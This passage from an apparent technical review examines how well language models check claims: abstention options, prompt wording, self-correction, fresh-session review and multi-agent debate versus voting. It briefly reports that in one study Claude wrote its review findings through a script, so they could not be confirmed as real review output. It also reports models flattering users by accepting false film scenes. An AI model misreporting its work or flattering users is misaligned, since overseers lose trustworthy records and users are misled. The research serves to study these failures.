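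*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) let models answer "I don't know" instead of forcing a choice. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model each wrote two statements meant to be true and two meant to be false about each of 1,000 films, then judged all the statements. When they answered true or false, the models matched the intended labels 91–95% of the time. This figure excludes the "I don't know" answers, so it doesn't show how the models would have done if forced to choose. The labels also came from the models, so a false statement counts as true if the model that wrote it labelled it true. GPT-5 agreed with 98.9% of its own labels and 84.8% of Claude's, and its agreement with its own labels measures consistency more than accuracy.

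Logic tests give stronger evidence that the options matter. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, asked five models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown given a set of premises. In half of the 1,240 problems, the premises didn't settle whether the conclusion was true. When the prompt left out some options, the share of these undecidable problems that GPT-3.5 recognized fell from 76% to 8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share rose from 52% to 80%. The paper's example of an incomplete prompt still includes "unknown", so this isn't a clean test of removing that option. "Unknown" also has a different meaning here, because a model can determine with certainty that the premises are insufficient.

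A clean test would give the same verifier the same factual claims with and without the option to answer "I don't know", then compare how many false claims it accepts and how many true claims it fails to accept. No such test seems to have been published. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that most errors that persisted after rewording were replaced by expressions of uncertainty once the instructions allowed them, but their models were answering questions, not judging claims.

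If the verifier may decline, it also needs to know how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a rule for benchmarks that could equally go into a verification prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, where a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer that is correct with probability p then has an expected score of

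p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure does better by declining. If mistakes cost nothing, as on most benchmarks, it should always guess. The rule assumes that the model can estimate p, and a verifier that is confident in a false claim will still accept it.

### Wording

Small changes to a prompt can greatly shift a verifier's threshold. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, a prompt that named the three labels without defining them lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on decidable problems from 63% to 12% and raised it on undecidable ones from 27% to 70%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both figures rose by about five points. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when what a verifier accepts changes completely. With GPT-3.5, adding worked examples changed overall accuracy only from 48.8% to 50.0%,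 but accuracy on decidable problems rose from 21% to 99% and accuracy on undecidable ones fell from 76% to less than 1%.

A question can also presuppose that the claim is true. After their verification test, Dutta and colleagues had a user chat with each model about a film and mention two of the model's own false statements as favorite scenes. DeepSeek went along with 64.6% of them and Gemini with 58.7%, often praising the user's choice. GPT-5 accepted 13.3%, Grok 4 11.2%, and Claude very few. When asked directly, the models had labeled most of the scenes they later accepted as false. This supports asking a neutral question in a new session, at least for the models that were easily led. The researchers had no independent record of which scenes exist, so a few of these changed answers may have been corrections.

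The tone of a claim may also affect whether people report errors in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral scenario and asked whether it contained an error. The odds that a reader would report an error were about 40% lower with confident wording than with neutral wording. When the reasoning had no planted error, 15.5% of readers still reported one. It's unclear whether models judging factual claims react to tone in the same way, but removing phrases such as "without doubt" from a claim before checking it takes little effort.

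### Repeating the same call

Kumaran and colleagues asked for each verdict only once, but their results still show what a vote over repeated calls would do. They ran the model at temperature zero, so each verdict was the more likely letter, and a vote over many sampled verdicts would settle on the same one. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers, and we should expect roughly the same rate from a vote over many identical calls.

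Most of those calls would give the same verdict when repeated. In a sample of 1,000 questions, the average difference between the log probabilities of Y and N was 14.2, which corresponds to Y being more than a million times as likely as N. Some verdicts must have been much closer, and sampling could change those. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on Gemma's activations at the line break after the answer, before the model had read the instruction to verify. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the eventual verdict. Much of the judgment therefore seems to be formed once the model has read the question and answer, so repeating the prompt would mostly produce the same judgment.

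These findings apply to one-letter verdicts. A model that reasons first might include a relevant fact in one session and omit it in another, or accept the lottery numbers in one and treat them as a possible trick in the next. Majority voting helped in Cohen and colleagues' cross-examinations, where the questions could change between attempts. No published study seems to compare one call with many on the same factual claims when the model reasons before giving a plain true-or-false verdict.

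### The link between generating and judging errors

Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's errors in judging validity put a lower limit on its errors in generating text. They start by turning a language model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability of generating it is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Half of the test consists of valid statements drawn from the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half of false statements drawn uniformly at random. Then

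generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

δ is the difference between the share of statements the classifier accepts in the model's output and the share it accepts in the training data. It measures miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

To see why the bound holds, start with twice the classification error rate. This equals the share of valid test statements that the classifier rejects plus the share of false ones that it accepts. Each of these shares forces the model to generate errors:

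- Every accepted false statement has a generation probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts a share s of the false statements, the model generates them with a total probability of at least s.
- If the classifier rejects a share r of the valid training statements, the model must give a probability of at least r − δ to rejected statements as a whole. The valid ones among them have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total. The rest of the probability must go to errors.

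Adding the two amounts gives the bound. For questions about birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and at most two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the model's error rate when generating answers must be at least 19.5% minus δ. For a question with only one wrong answer, the correction is at least 1 and the bound is useless, but Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple-choice questions.

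The theorem does not show that a model can judge its own claims better than it generates them. It puts the generation error rate at about twice the classification error rate or more, but the false statements in its test are random, whereas a verifier has to catch the ones the model actually writes. If a model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 0.3, far above the threshold of 1/364, the theorem's classifier accepts it. The classifier is therefore worst on the errors that the model makes most often. It also uses generation probabilities, while a true-or-false prompt asks for a separate judgment, which may be better or worse and whose accuracy the theorem does not limit.

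The theorem also doesn't make false statements inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, and it avoids the bound by being badly calibrated in the sense of δ. Post-training can move a model in the same direction. A verifier that deletes doubtful claims can have the same effect, because the remaining text no longer has to match the training distribution. A check can therefore make a text more accurate despite the bound, if the verifier can recognize the errors and the reader can accept a shorter text.

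## Reviewing a finished text in a new session

True-or-false checks require someone to pick out the claims first. A simpler method is to paste the whole text into a new session and ask the model to list the errors. The model then has to find the doubtful claims as well as judge them, and it can miss errors or report ones that aren't there.

People often ask for a review in the same conversation that produced the text, where the model can still see its instructions and earlier replies. A review in a new session takes little compute, because the reviewer reads only the finished text. Early results suggested that it also finds more errors, but this is less certain than it first appeared.

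### Self-correction in the same conversation

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. The models got no hint about whether the first answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any review and after up to two reviews.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two |
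|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Reviewing never raised accuracy above that of the first answer. HotpotQA, the test that depends most on factual recall, had only 100 questions, so GPT-4's drop there amounts to six answers.

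The models changed too many correct answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. It couldn't identify which answers were already correct. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was correct, GPT-3.5 fixed some of its mistakes, and its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

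The wording of the review request also affected accuracy. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 43.5% after a request to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% after "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." On CommonsenseQA, the second wording lowered accuracy more.

These results are a good reason to distrust self-correction in models of that period, but they don't show that the conversation caused the problem. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review biases the model away from its best answer. If so, the same request could have a similar effect in a new session, which they didn't test.

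### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives more direct evidence that it matters where an error appears. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. In one case, a model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but ended its reply without a correction when the statement was in its own reply.

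The blind spot is defined as

B = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

The blind spot, B, is 0 when the location of an error makes no difference and 1 when the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. On grade-school word problems, average accuracy was 88.1% with the error in the user's message and 18.3% with it in the model's reply, so B is about 0.79. On trivial questions, accuracy was 91.0% and 49.9%, respectively. The average blind spot was 0.645 across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering.

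Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. Most leading models now reason, so the blind spot is a weaker argument for new sessions.

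Tsui's experiment also differs from an actual review. Tsui didn't ask for a review in either condition, and inserted the errors in the model's replies. A user who asks for a review in the same conversation starts a new turn and tells the model to look for mistakes, which may already remove some of the blind spot.

Errors that the models had made themselves were much harder to fix. Tsui showed two small models their own factual errors in a user's message, as if someone else had made them. Llama 3.1 8B corrected only 10.8% of its 130 errors, and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of its 76. Tsui treats such figures as a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to catch.

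An earlier study found much better results from checking in a new session. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, which the models tended to answer before working out the solution. They then justified their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization, but in a separate session it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. In new sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false supporting claims as incorrect, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

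Those claims were unusually easy to catch because the models had generated them to support a hasty answer, often despite having the correct information, and the researchers asked about each one directly. The researchers didn't ask the models to check the same claims in the original conversation, so the percentages don't measure the benefit of a new session.

A model's earlier replies can also make its later answers less accurate. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models 48 math problems one piece at a time and compared their final answers with and without their own replies in the context. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 89.6% to 68.8% and Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama-4 Scout had a smaller drop that could be due to chance. The models were solving problems rather than reviewing finished text. Mistral-7B's accuracy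 fell partly because it kept requesting more information after receiving the whole problem.

### Cross-Context Review

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews of the same texts in old and new sessions. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The model then planted five errors in each text, one of each of these types:

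- a factual error, such as crediting a protocol developed by Anthropic to OpenAI
- an internal contradiction
- something that would fail in the intended setting
- something that the audience could misunderstand
- a missing piece of important information

This gave 150 known errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each text under four conditions, with three runs of each, for a total of 360 reviews:

- In a fresh-session review, the model saw only the text.
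- In a same-session review, it also saw the conversation that produced the text.
- In a repeated same-session review, it reviewed the text a second time with its first review in view.
- In a review with the request, a new session saw the text and the original instructions for writing it.

A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later study of the same texts, gives the full rule. A finding gets 3 points for naming the same line as the error, or 1 point for naming a line within five of it. It gets up to 4 more points for the share of the error's keywords it contains, and 1 more for the right error type. A finding with at least 2 points counts as a match.

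A finding can therefore count as a match just by pointing to the right line, even if it describes a different problem. The rule also counts a finding as a false positive if it correctly identifies an error that Claude made by accident while writing the text, because that error wasn't planted. Song didn't check the program's matches by hand.

The table gives the corrected results. Precision, recall and F1 here treat the planted errors as the target.

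| Review | Findings per text | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 | Factual errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 | 48% |
| Same session | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7, 28.6, excluded | 50% |
| New session with the request | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 | 41% |
| Same session, repeated | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 | 40% |

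For factual errors, a review in a new session had no advantage over a single review in the old one. Factual errors were the easiest type to detect, yet each review found only about half of the 30 planted. Depending on the condition, 69–80% of all findings matched no planted error. Every finding would therefore need checking, and applying the suggested changes automatically could easily introduce new errors.

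### The revised conclusion

The first version of the paper reported that fresh-session review was significantly better than all three alternatives. It based the significance tests on the first run alone, in which the fresh session had by far its best result, and stated that the ranking was the same in every run. Song later corrected this, as the fresh session came first only in the first run.

Song also found that Claude had copied the review findings into structured files and that nobody had kept its raw output. In the third run of the same-session review, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song couldn't confirm that the descriptions were real review output, so the revised version excludes that run.

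The revised analysis uses the average of the available runs and corrects for the number of comparisons. The p-value for the difference between fresh-session review and single same-session review is 0.26. It is 0.057 when fresh-session review is compared with review in a new session with the request, and 0.004 when it is compared with repeated same-session review. Only the last difference is statistically significant, but all three would be if the doubtful run were included.

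Excluding the run was reasonable, but it had the lowest F1 of the same-session runs, 19.4%. The comparison with a single self-review is therefore inconclusive. The fresh session's F1 varied by more than 13 points between runs, far more than the 1.5-point difference between the two averages.

### Differences other than the session

Even the remaining result may not be due to the new session. The prompt specified for the repeated review included an instruction to focus on parts the model hadn't mentioned before, so a model that followed it would leave out errors it had already found. The repeated review averaged 5.5 findings, about as many as a first review, so its score probably counts only the findings from the second review. In that case, the prompt alone could explain some of the repeated review's low recall.

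The experiment also compares one fresh review with the second of two reviews in the old session. The choice of where to do a second review should depend on how many errors each pair of reviews finds in total. In Song's later study, two fresh reviews together found 30.0–42.7% of the planted errors, depending on which runs Song combined. A first and a repeated same-session review together found 35.3% in the first run, within that range. These figures exclude false positives, but they don't suggest that a fresh session finds many errors that the old one would miss.

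The two kinds of session also found mostly the same errors. Song compared pairs of reviews of the same text and calculated what percentage of the errors found by either review were found by both. The average was 59.9% for a fresh review paired with a same-session review, and 52.2% for two fresh reviews. If the earlier conversation made the reviewer miss particular errors, we would expect less overlap between a fresh review and a same-session review than between two fresh reviews. Reviews by a different model overlapped less with the fresh reviews.

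Only the same-session reviewer saw the original request. F1 was almost five points lower when a new session included the request, a larger difference than the one between fresh-session and same-session review. That drop was not statistically significant, but it makes it hard to attribute any result to the conversation alone.

Another difference was that same-session reviews were in Korean, while many fresh-session reviews were in English because the new session had no earlier conversation to set the language. Claude may review better in English, but the program that matched its findings against Korean keywords may have missed some correct findings written in English. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

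One person ran the whole experiment, using one model and planted errors. Cohen and colleagues' results with deliberately false answers suggest that planted errors can be easier to catch than a model's own. The missing raw output also means nobody can fully check the remaining runs, which Song describes as unverified.

### Tests on code, news and research papers

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for new sessions in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had models write fixes for software bugs and rate how likely each fix was to be correct. Software tests then showed which fixes worked. Ratings in a new context separated working from failing fixes with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.92 when the model rated the fix in the next turn of the same conversation and 0.89 when it did so in the same response as the fix.

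This supports the idea that a model judges its work too generously right after producing it. However, a reviewer can often find a bug by reasoning through the code, whereas reasoning alone wouldn't reveal a wrong opening year for a museum.

Song's later study includes a small test closer to ordinary fact-checking, using 12 news articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. Three fresh reviews of each article together found 55.8% of the 43 known errors. Across the three models tested, only 12.7–15.5% of findings matched a known error. Song didn't include a same-session review for comparison.

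A fresh reviewer often misses even errors that can be found without outside knowledge. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers. Each contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, such as a number in a table. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. These rates don't account for false alarms, which the second prompt may also have increased.

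Telling the reviewer what to check also helped when Song used fresh sessions to review the Cross-Context Review paper. One session found 15 errors in the draft but missed wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 reference entries. A later session, told to check the references, found those names. The first published version still contained the false statement that the ranking held in all three runs.

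### Repeated review rounds

One review misses most of the planted errors. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review helps, using Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 30 texts. The first reviewer saw only the text. A second session then reviewed the text with no other information, with the first reviewer's questions about it, or with those questions plus answers from a separate session acting as the author. Song pooled the findings from both rounds.

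| Review | Planted errors found, out of 5 | Repeated findings | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2.64 | 1.43 | 5.23 | 29.7% | 52.9% | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions | 2.96 | 3.27 | 9.17 | 19.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 3.70 | 8.47 | 20.4% | 60.7% | 30.3% |
| Second round with the text alone | 3.10 | 5.60 | 9.70 | 16.8% | 62.0% | 26.3% |

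These percentages aren't comparable with those from the first experiment. Song attributes the higher F1 for a single review (37.6%, up from 28.6%) to an improved matching program. But the single reviews also listed about twice as many findings as before, so the reviews had changed too.

A second round with questions and answers raised false positives by 62%, from 5.2 to 8.5 per text. It found about one new planted error for every nine new false positives, and it found no new planted errors in half of the texts. In a pilot on ten texts, a third round lowered F1 further, from 27.0% to 21.6%.

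Song attributes this to pressure on the reviewer to report something new after the obvious errors have been found. That can't be the explanation when the second reviewer was given only the text, with no indication that a first review existed. Yet this condition had the most false positives, though Song ran it only once. Pooling two lists combines the false positives from both, so some increase is likely even if the second review is as good as the first.

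The scoring makes the decline look larger than it is. When both rounds report the same planted error, the second report counts as a false positive and lowers precision, although a person could merge the two. If we remove these duplicates, the averages in the table imply an F1 of about 41% for one round and 35% for two independent rounds, a difference of around six points instead of eleven. Some of the other false positives might also be real errors that nobody planted, although Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and found none.

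The questions and answers caused a separate problem. When Song asked the second reviewer in the pilot to check the author's answers as well, it began to criticize them instead of the text. In one case, three of its four new findings were about the conversation. Song's pilot then used a revised prompt that limited the answers to reference use, but this lowered false positives only from 11.4 to 10.5 per text. Giving a reviewer more context can defeat part of the purpose of a fresh session, as showing the draft to the model did in some of the Chain-of-Verification experiments.

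The results depend heavily on how one combines the reviews. Keeping every finding from two reviews raises recall but lowers precision, as does the earlier rule that keeps a claim only if every check accepts it. Song also ran three independent single reviews and kept only the findings that appeared in at least two. This gave an F1 of 39.3%, versus 37.6% for one review. The gain is small for three times as many reviews, and Song reports no significance test. The vote removes false alarms that occur in only one review, but it also discards real errors that only one review found, and it can't recover errors that all three missed.

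## Debate between copies of a model

Two fresh reviews of the same text produce two lists that someone has to reconcile. In multi-agent debate, copies of the model do this themselves. They answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the method in a paper whose first version appeared in 2023. It works as follows:

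1. Each copy, called an agent, answers the question in its own session.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers, including their reasoning, and a request to update its own.
3. The second step repeats for a set number of rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

Only the first round of a debate uses fresh contexts. In later rounds, every agent can see its own earlier answer and those of the others, so an error can spread from one agent to the rest. Three matching answers at the end of a debate are therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than three from separate sessions.

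### The first results on factual tasks

Du and colleagues used three GPT-3.5 agents and two rounds of debate. Their factual tasks included writing short biographies of 524 computer scientists and answering 100 questions from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Method | Biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| One answer, then self-review | 68.3 | 57.7 |
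| Vote over six answers | – | 67.0 |
| Debate | 73.8 | 71.1 |

The vote used six answers to match the six that three agents produce in two rounds of debate. On MMLU, debate beat the vote by about four questions out of 100, which is less than the standard error of either score. The difference was the same with GPT-4, where debate scored 88% and the vote 84%, also on 100 questions.

The biographies had no voting baseline, because there is no obvious way to vote on whole texts. ChatGPT scored each biography by comparing it with a list of facts from Wikipedia. The researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand and found that 93 were right. But a false statement about something missing from the list did not lower the score. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wrote that David S. Johnson won the Turing Award in 2013, though he never won it, and repeated the claim after reading the other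 agent's biography.

Agents readily changed their answers on facts where their separate answers had varied. Asked where the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born, one agent first answered Spain and the other Cuba. Both then settled on Cuba, the correct answer, and cited "further research", though neither could have done any. When all the copies gave the same answer from the start, it was very difficult to persuade one to change it. Debate therefore seems to affect mostly errors that disagreement between samples would also reveal, and errors that all the copies share are likely to remain.

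### Debate and voting at equal cost

Many later studies compared debate with a single answer, which mixes the effect of discussion with that of drawing more samples. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two in *Debate or Vote* by taking a vote among five agents before the agents read each other's answers. The study used two small models and seven tests covering mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and other subjects. The debates in the table ran for two rounds.

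| Model and test | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 74.4% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 67.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven tests | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven tests | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

Voting raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points across both models, but the discussion that followed erased about 40% of that gain. Accuracy was even lower after longer debates. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 70.5%, lower than with a single answer.

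Most of the loss came from mathematics, though. On arithmetic, Qwen's accuracy was 99% with a vote and 76% after a debate. Without the two mathematics tests, voting and debate were almost equal, at 67.6% and 67.5%, compared with 62.3% for one answer, so the discussion took more computation without improving accuracy over voting.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting on 23 open models. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the vote used nine separate answers, so both methods used the same number of answers. Average accuracy on MMLU was 69.9% for one answer, 76.5% for debate and 76.8% for the vote. On CommonsenseQA, the figures were 72.6%, 78.3% and 80.6%. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because the agents reread one another's answers in every round.

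Ferreira and colleagues repeated the biography task too, for 40 computer scientists. Three judging models used a reference article to label each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. Debate raised the share of verifiable claims that were correct only from 54.6% in single biographies to 55.6%. Nine separate biographies scored 64.6% when pooled, but that figure is harder to interpret because they are not one finished text and the score depends on how the researchers pooled them.

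They also found a technical fault that may have made debate look worse in other studies. Long debates filled the models' context windows, and some agents then returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points at first, but by less than 0.1 after they reran the affected debates with larger windows.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed nine published studies of debate and other systems in which models exchange messages. In 474 comparisons with a vote or another baseline that also used extra computation, these systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better than the baseline 74% of the time. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so the average doesn't represent the whole literature. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly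 better than voting on average, but many of its wins were offset by losses.

Evidence from the largest models is limited. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because leading models get so many of these questions right that debate could barely improve their accuracy.

### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why discussion adds so little. They model an agent as a set of counts, one for each possible answer:

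1. An agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of its counts. Suppose it has 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time.
2. Five agents with the same counts each give an answer. On average, three are right and two are wrong.
3. Each agent adds the five answers to its counts. On average it now has 9 counts for the right answer and 6 for the wrong one, which is still 60%.

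In a particular debate, the agents' beliefs do move. If all five answers happen to be right, the share rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%, and if all five are wrong it falls to 6 out of 15, or 40%. Over many debates these changes cancel out. In general, if an agent has A counts in total, a share p of them for the right answer, and it reads N answers from agents with the same share, its expected new share is

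(pA + pN) / (A + N) = p.

Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

The result concerns the average agent, but it also suggests how debate can remove the benefit of a majority vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority answer is right 68% of the time. But if they debate until they all agree, their shared answer is right only 60% of the time in this model.

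All of this assumes that an agent counts answers without weighing the reasons behind them. The theorem shows that imitation alone can't raise average accuracy, but not whether good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the theorem predicts. Other results suggest that arguments do have some effect. When Du and colleagues showed agents only the others' final answers, MMLU accuracy was 63.0%, about the same as for a single answer, compared with 71.1% when agents also saw the reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents switched from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Debate therefore improved the average agent's accuracy, but a vote over the same number of independent answers improved the result at least as much.

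Whether a round of debate helps also depends on how accurate the agents already are. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model in which a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, one round changes accuracy by (1 − p)a − pb, which is positive only when p is below a/(a + b). With a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, debate improves accuracy if less than 67% of the agents are right and reduces it if more are.

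Choi and colleagues tested how much better debate could be by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Nobody has an answer key in practice, so they also tried rules that favor the majority's answer. The best of these reached 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting before any debate.

### Giving way to a wrong majority

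Agents often abandon correct answers because most of the others disagree. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. In ordinary debates, agents with a correct minority answer switched to a wrong majority's answer 41.7% of the time. Agents with a wrong minority answer switched to a correct majority's answer 79.3% of the time. Conformity therefore helps when the majority is right, but the majority may be wrong on questions about common misconceptions. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found a similar pattern on logic problems. Agents that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time, while pressure from a wrong majority made independent corrections less common.

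Debate can make copies of a model more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds. All five agents ended up giving the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Debate was also no more accurate than a vote over separate samples, at 56.7% against about 58%. Anyone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled far more often after a debate than before it.

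Training that makes models agreeable may contribute to consensus between copies. Du and colleagues found that agents based on a raw Llama 7B model reached consensus on 74.3% of MMLU questions, while agents based on a chat version, trained on human feedback, did so on all of them.

An agent that gives in to its peers may also still hold the information behind its original answer. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a model completed a factual statement alone and was then shown a unanimous wrong answer from scripted peers. The facts took two steps, such as identifying a country and then naming its capital. The activations of agents that gave in still represented the original intermediate step, for example the right country. The final consensus can therefore hide disagreement that remains in the models' activations.

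The same study tested what happens when an agent can't see its own earlier answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, hiding that answer raised the share of cases in which the model gave in from 8% to 89%, apparently because the earlier answer had acted as an anchor. A fresh reviewer that sees other reviewers' verdicts may be especially easy to sway, since it has no answer of its own. However, models differ, and this figure comes from a small one.

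Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tried a different change. They kept all the answers in the prompt but removed the labels showing who wrote them, so that an agent couldn't favor its own answer or a peer's because of its source. To measure this bias with the labels present, they compared how often an agent followed its peers with how often it stuck to its own answer. Across several models and tests, agents deferred to their peers far more often.

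Anonymity removes one bad reason for changing an answer, but an agent can still see that four answers match and one doesn't. In the counting model, the average accuracy of identical agents stays the same whether they weight their peers' answers more or less than their own, so we shouldn't expect anonymity alone to make a group of copies much more accurate.

### Large groups that come to believe false claims

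Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, a study from October 2026, looked at what happens when small changes of opinion accumulate in a large group. The experiment used eight open models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters and 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were common misconceptions and 15 had no settled answer. One misconception was that goldfish have a three-second memory. The procedure had three stages:

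1. The prompt gave a model an initial level of belief in a claim, such as 35%, and then a peer's level, such as 80%. Dhayalkar recorded the model's new level in 73,080 such exchanges.
2. Groups of 12 real agents exchanged their levels of belief for eight rounds.
3. A formula fitted to the first stage stood in for the models in simulations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds.

For four of the eight models, the simulated populations usually ended up believing the false claims. The two smallest models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, became more confident in a claim after an exchange, by nearly the same amount whether it was true or false. Even a small average increase of 0.02 per round adds up to 0.6 over 30 rounds. The false claims came to be believed by 83% of the simulated populations with Qwen2.5 7B and 88% with Gemma 3 4B. The groups of 12 real agents ended at average beliefs of 73% and 79%, respectively.

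Model size didn't determine the outcome. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B all rejected the false claims, though Qwen2.5 3B also tended to lower its belief in true ones. The pattern of connections between agents changed the real groups' final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while the choice of model changed it by up to 82.

These results may not carry over to leading models, which are far larger than any in the experiment. The exchanges also had much less content than a debate, because agents only passed on a percentage in a fixed sentence and gave no reasons. The groups of real agents discussed only two of the 15 false claims. Across all 15, single exchanges slightly lowered the average belief of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B in the claims, so groups of these two models might have rejected the falsehoods if they had discussed different ones.

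### Conditions under which debate can beat voting

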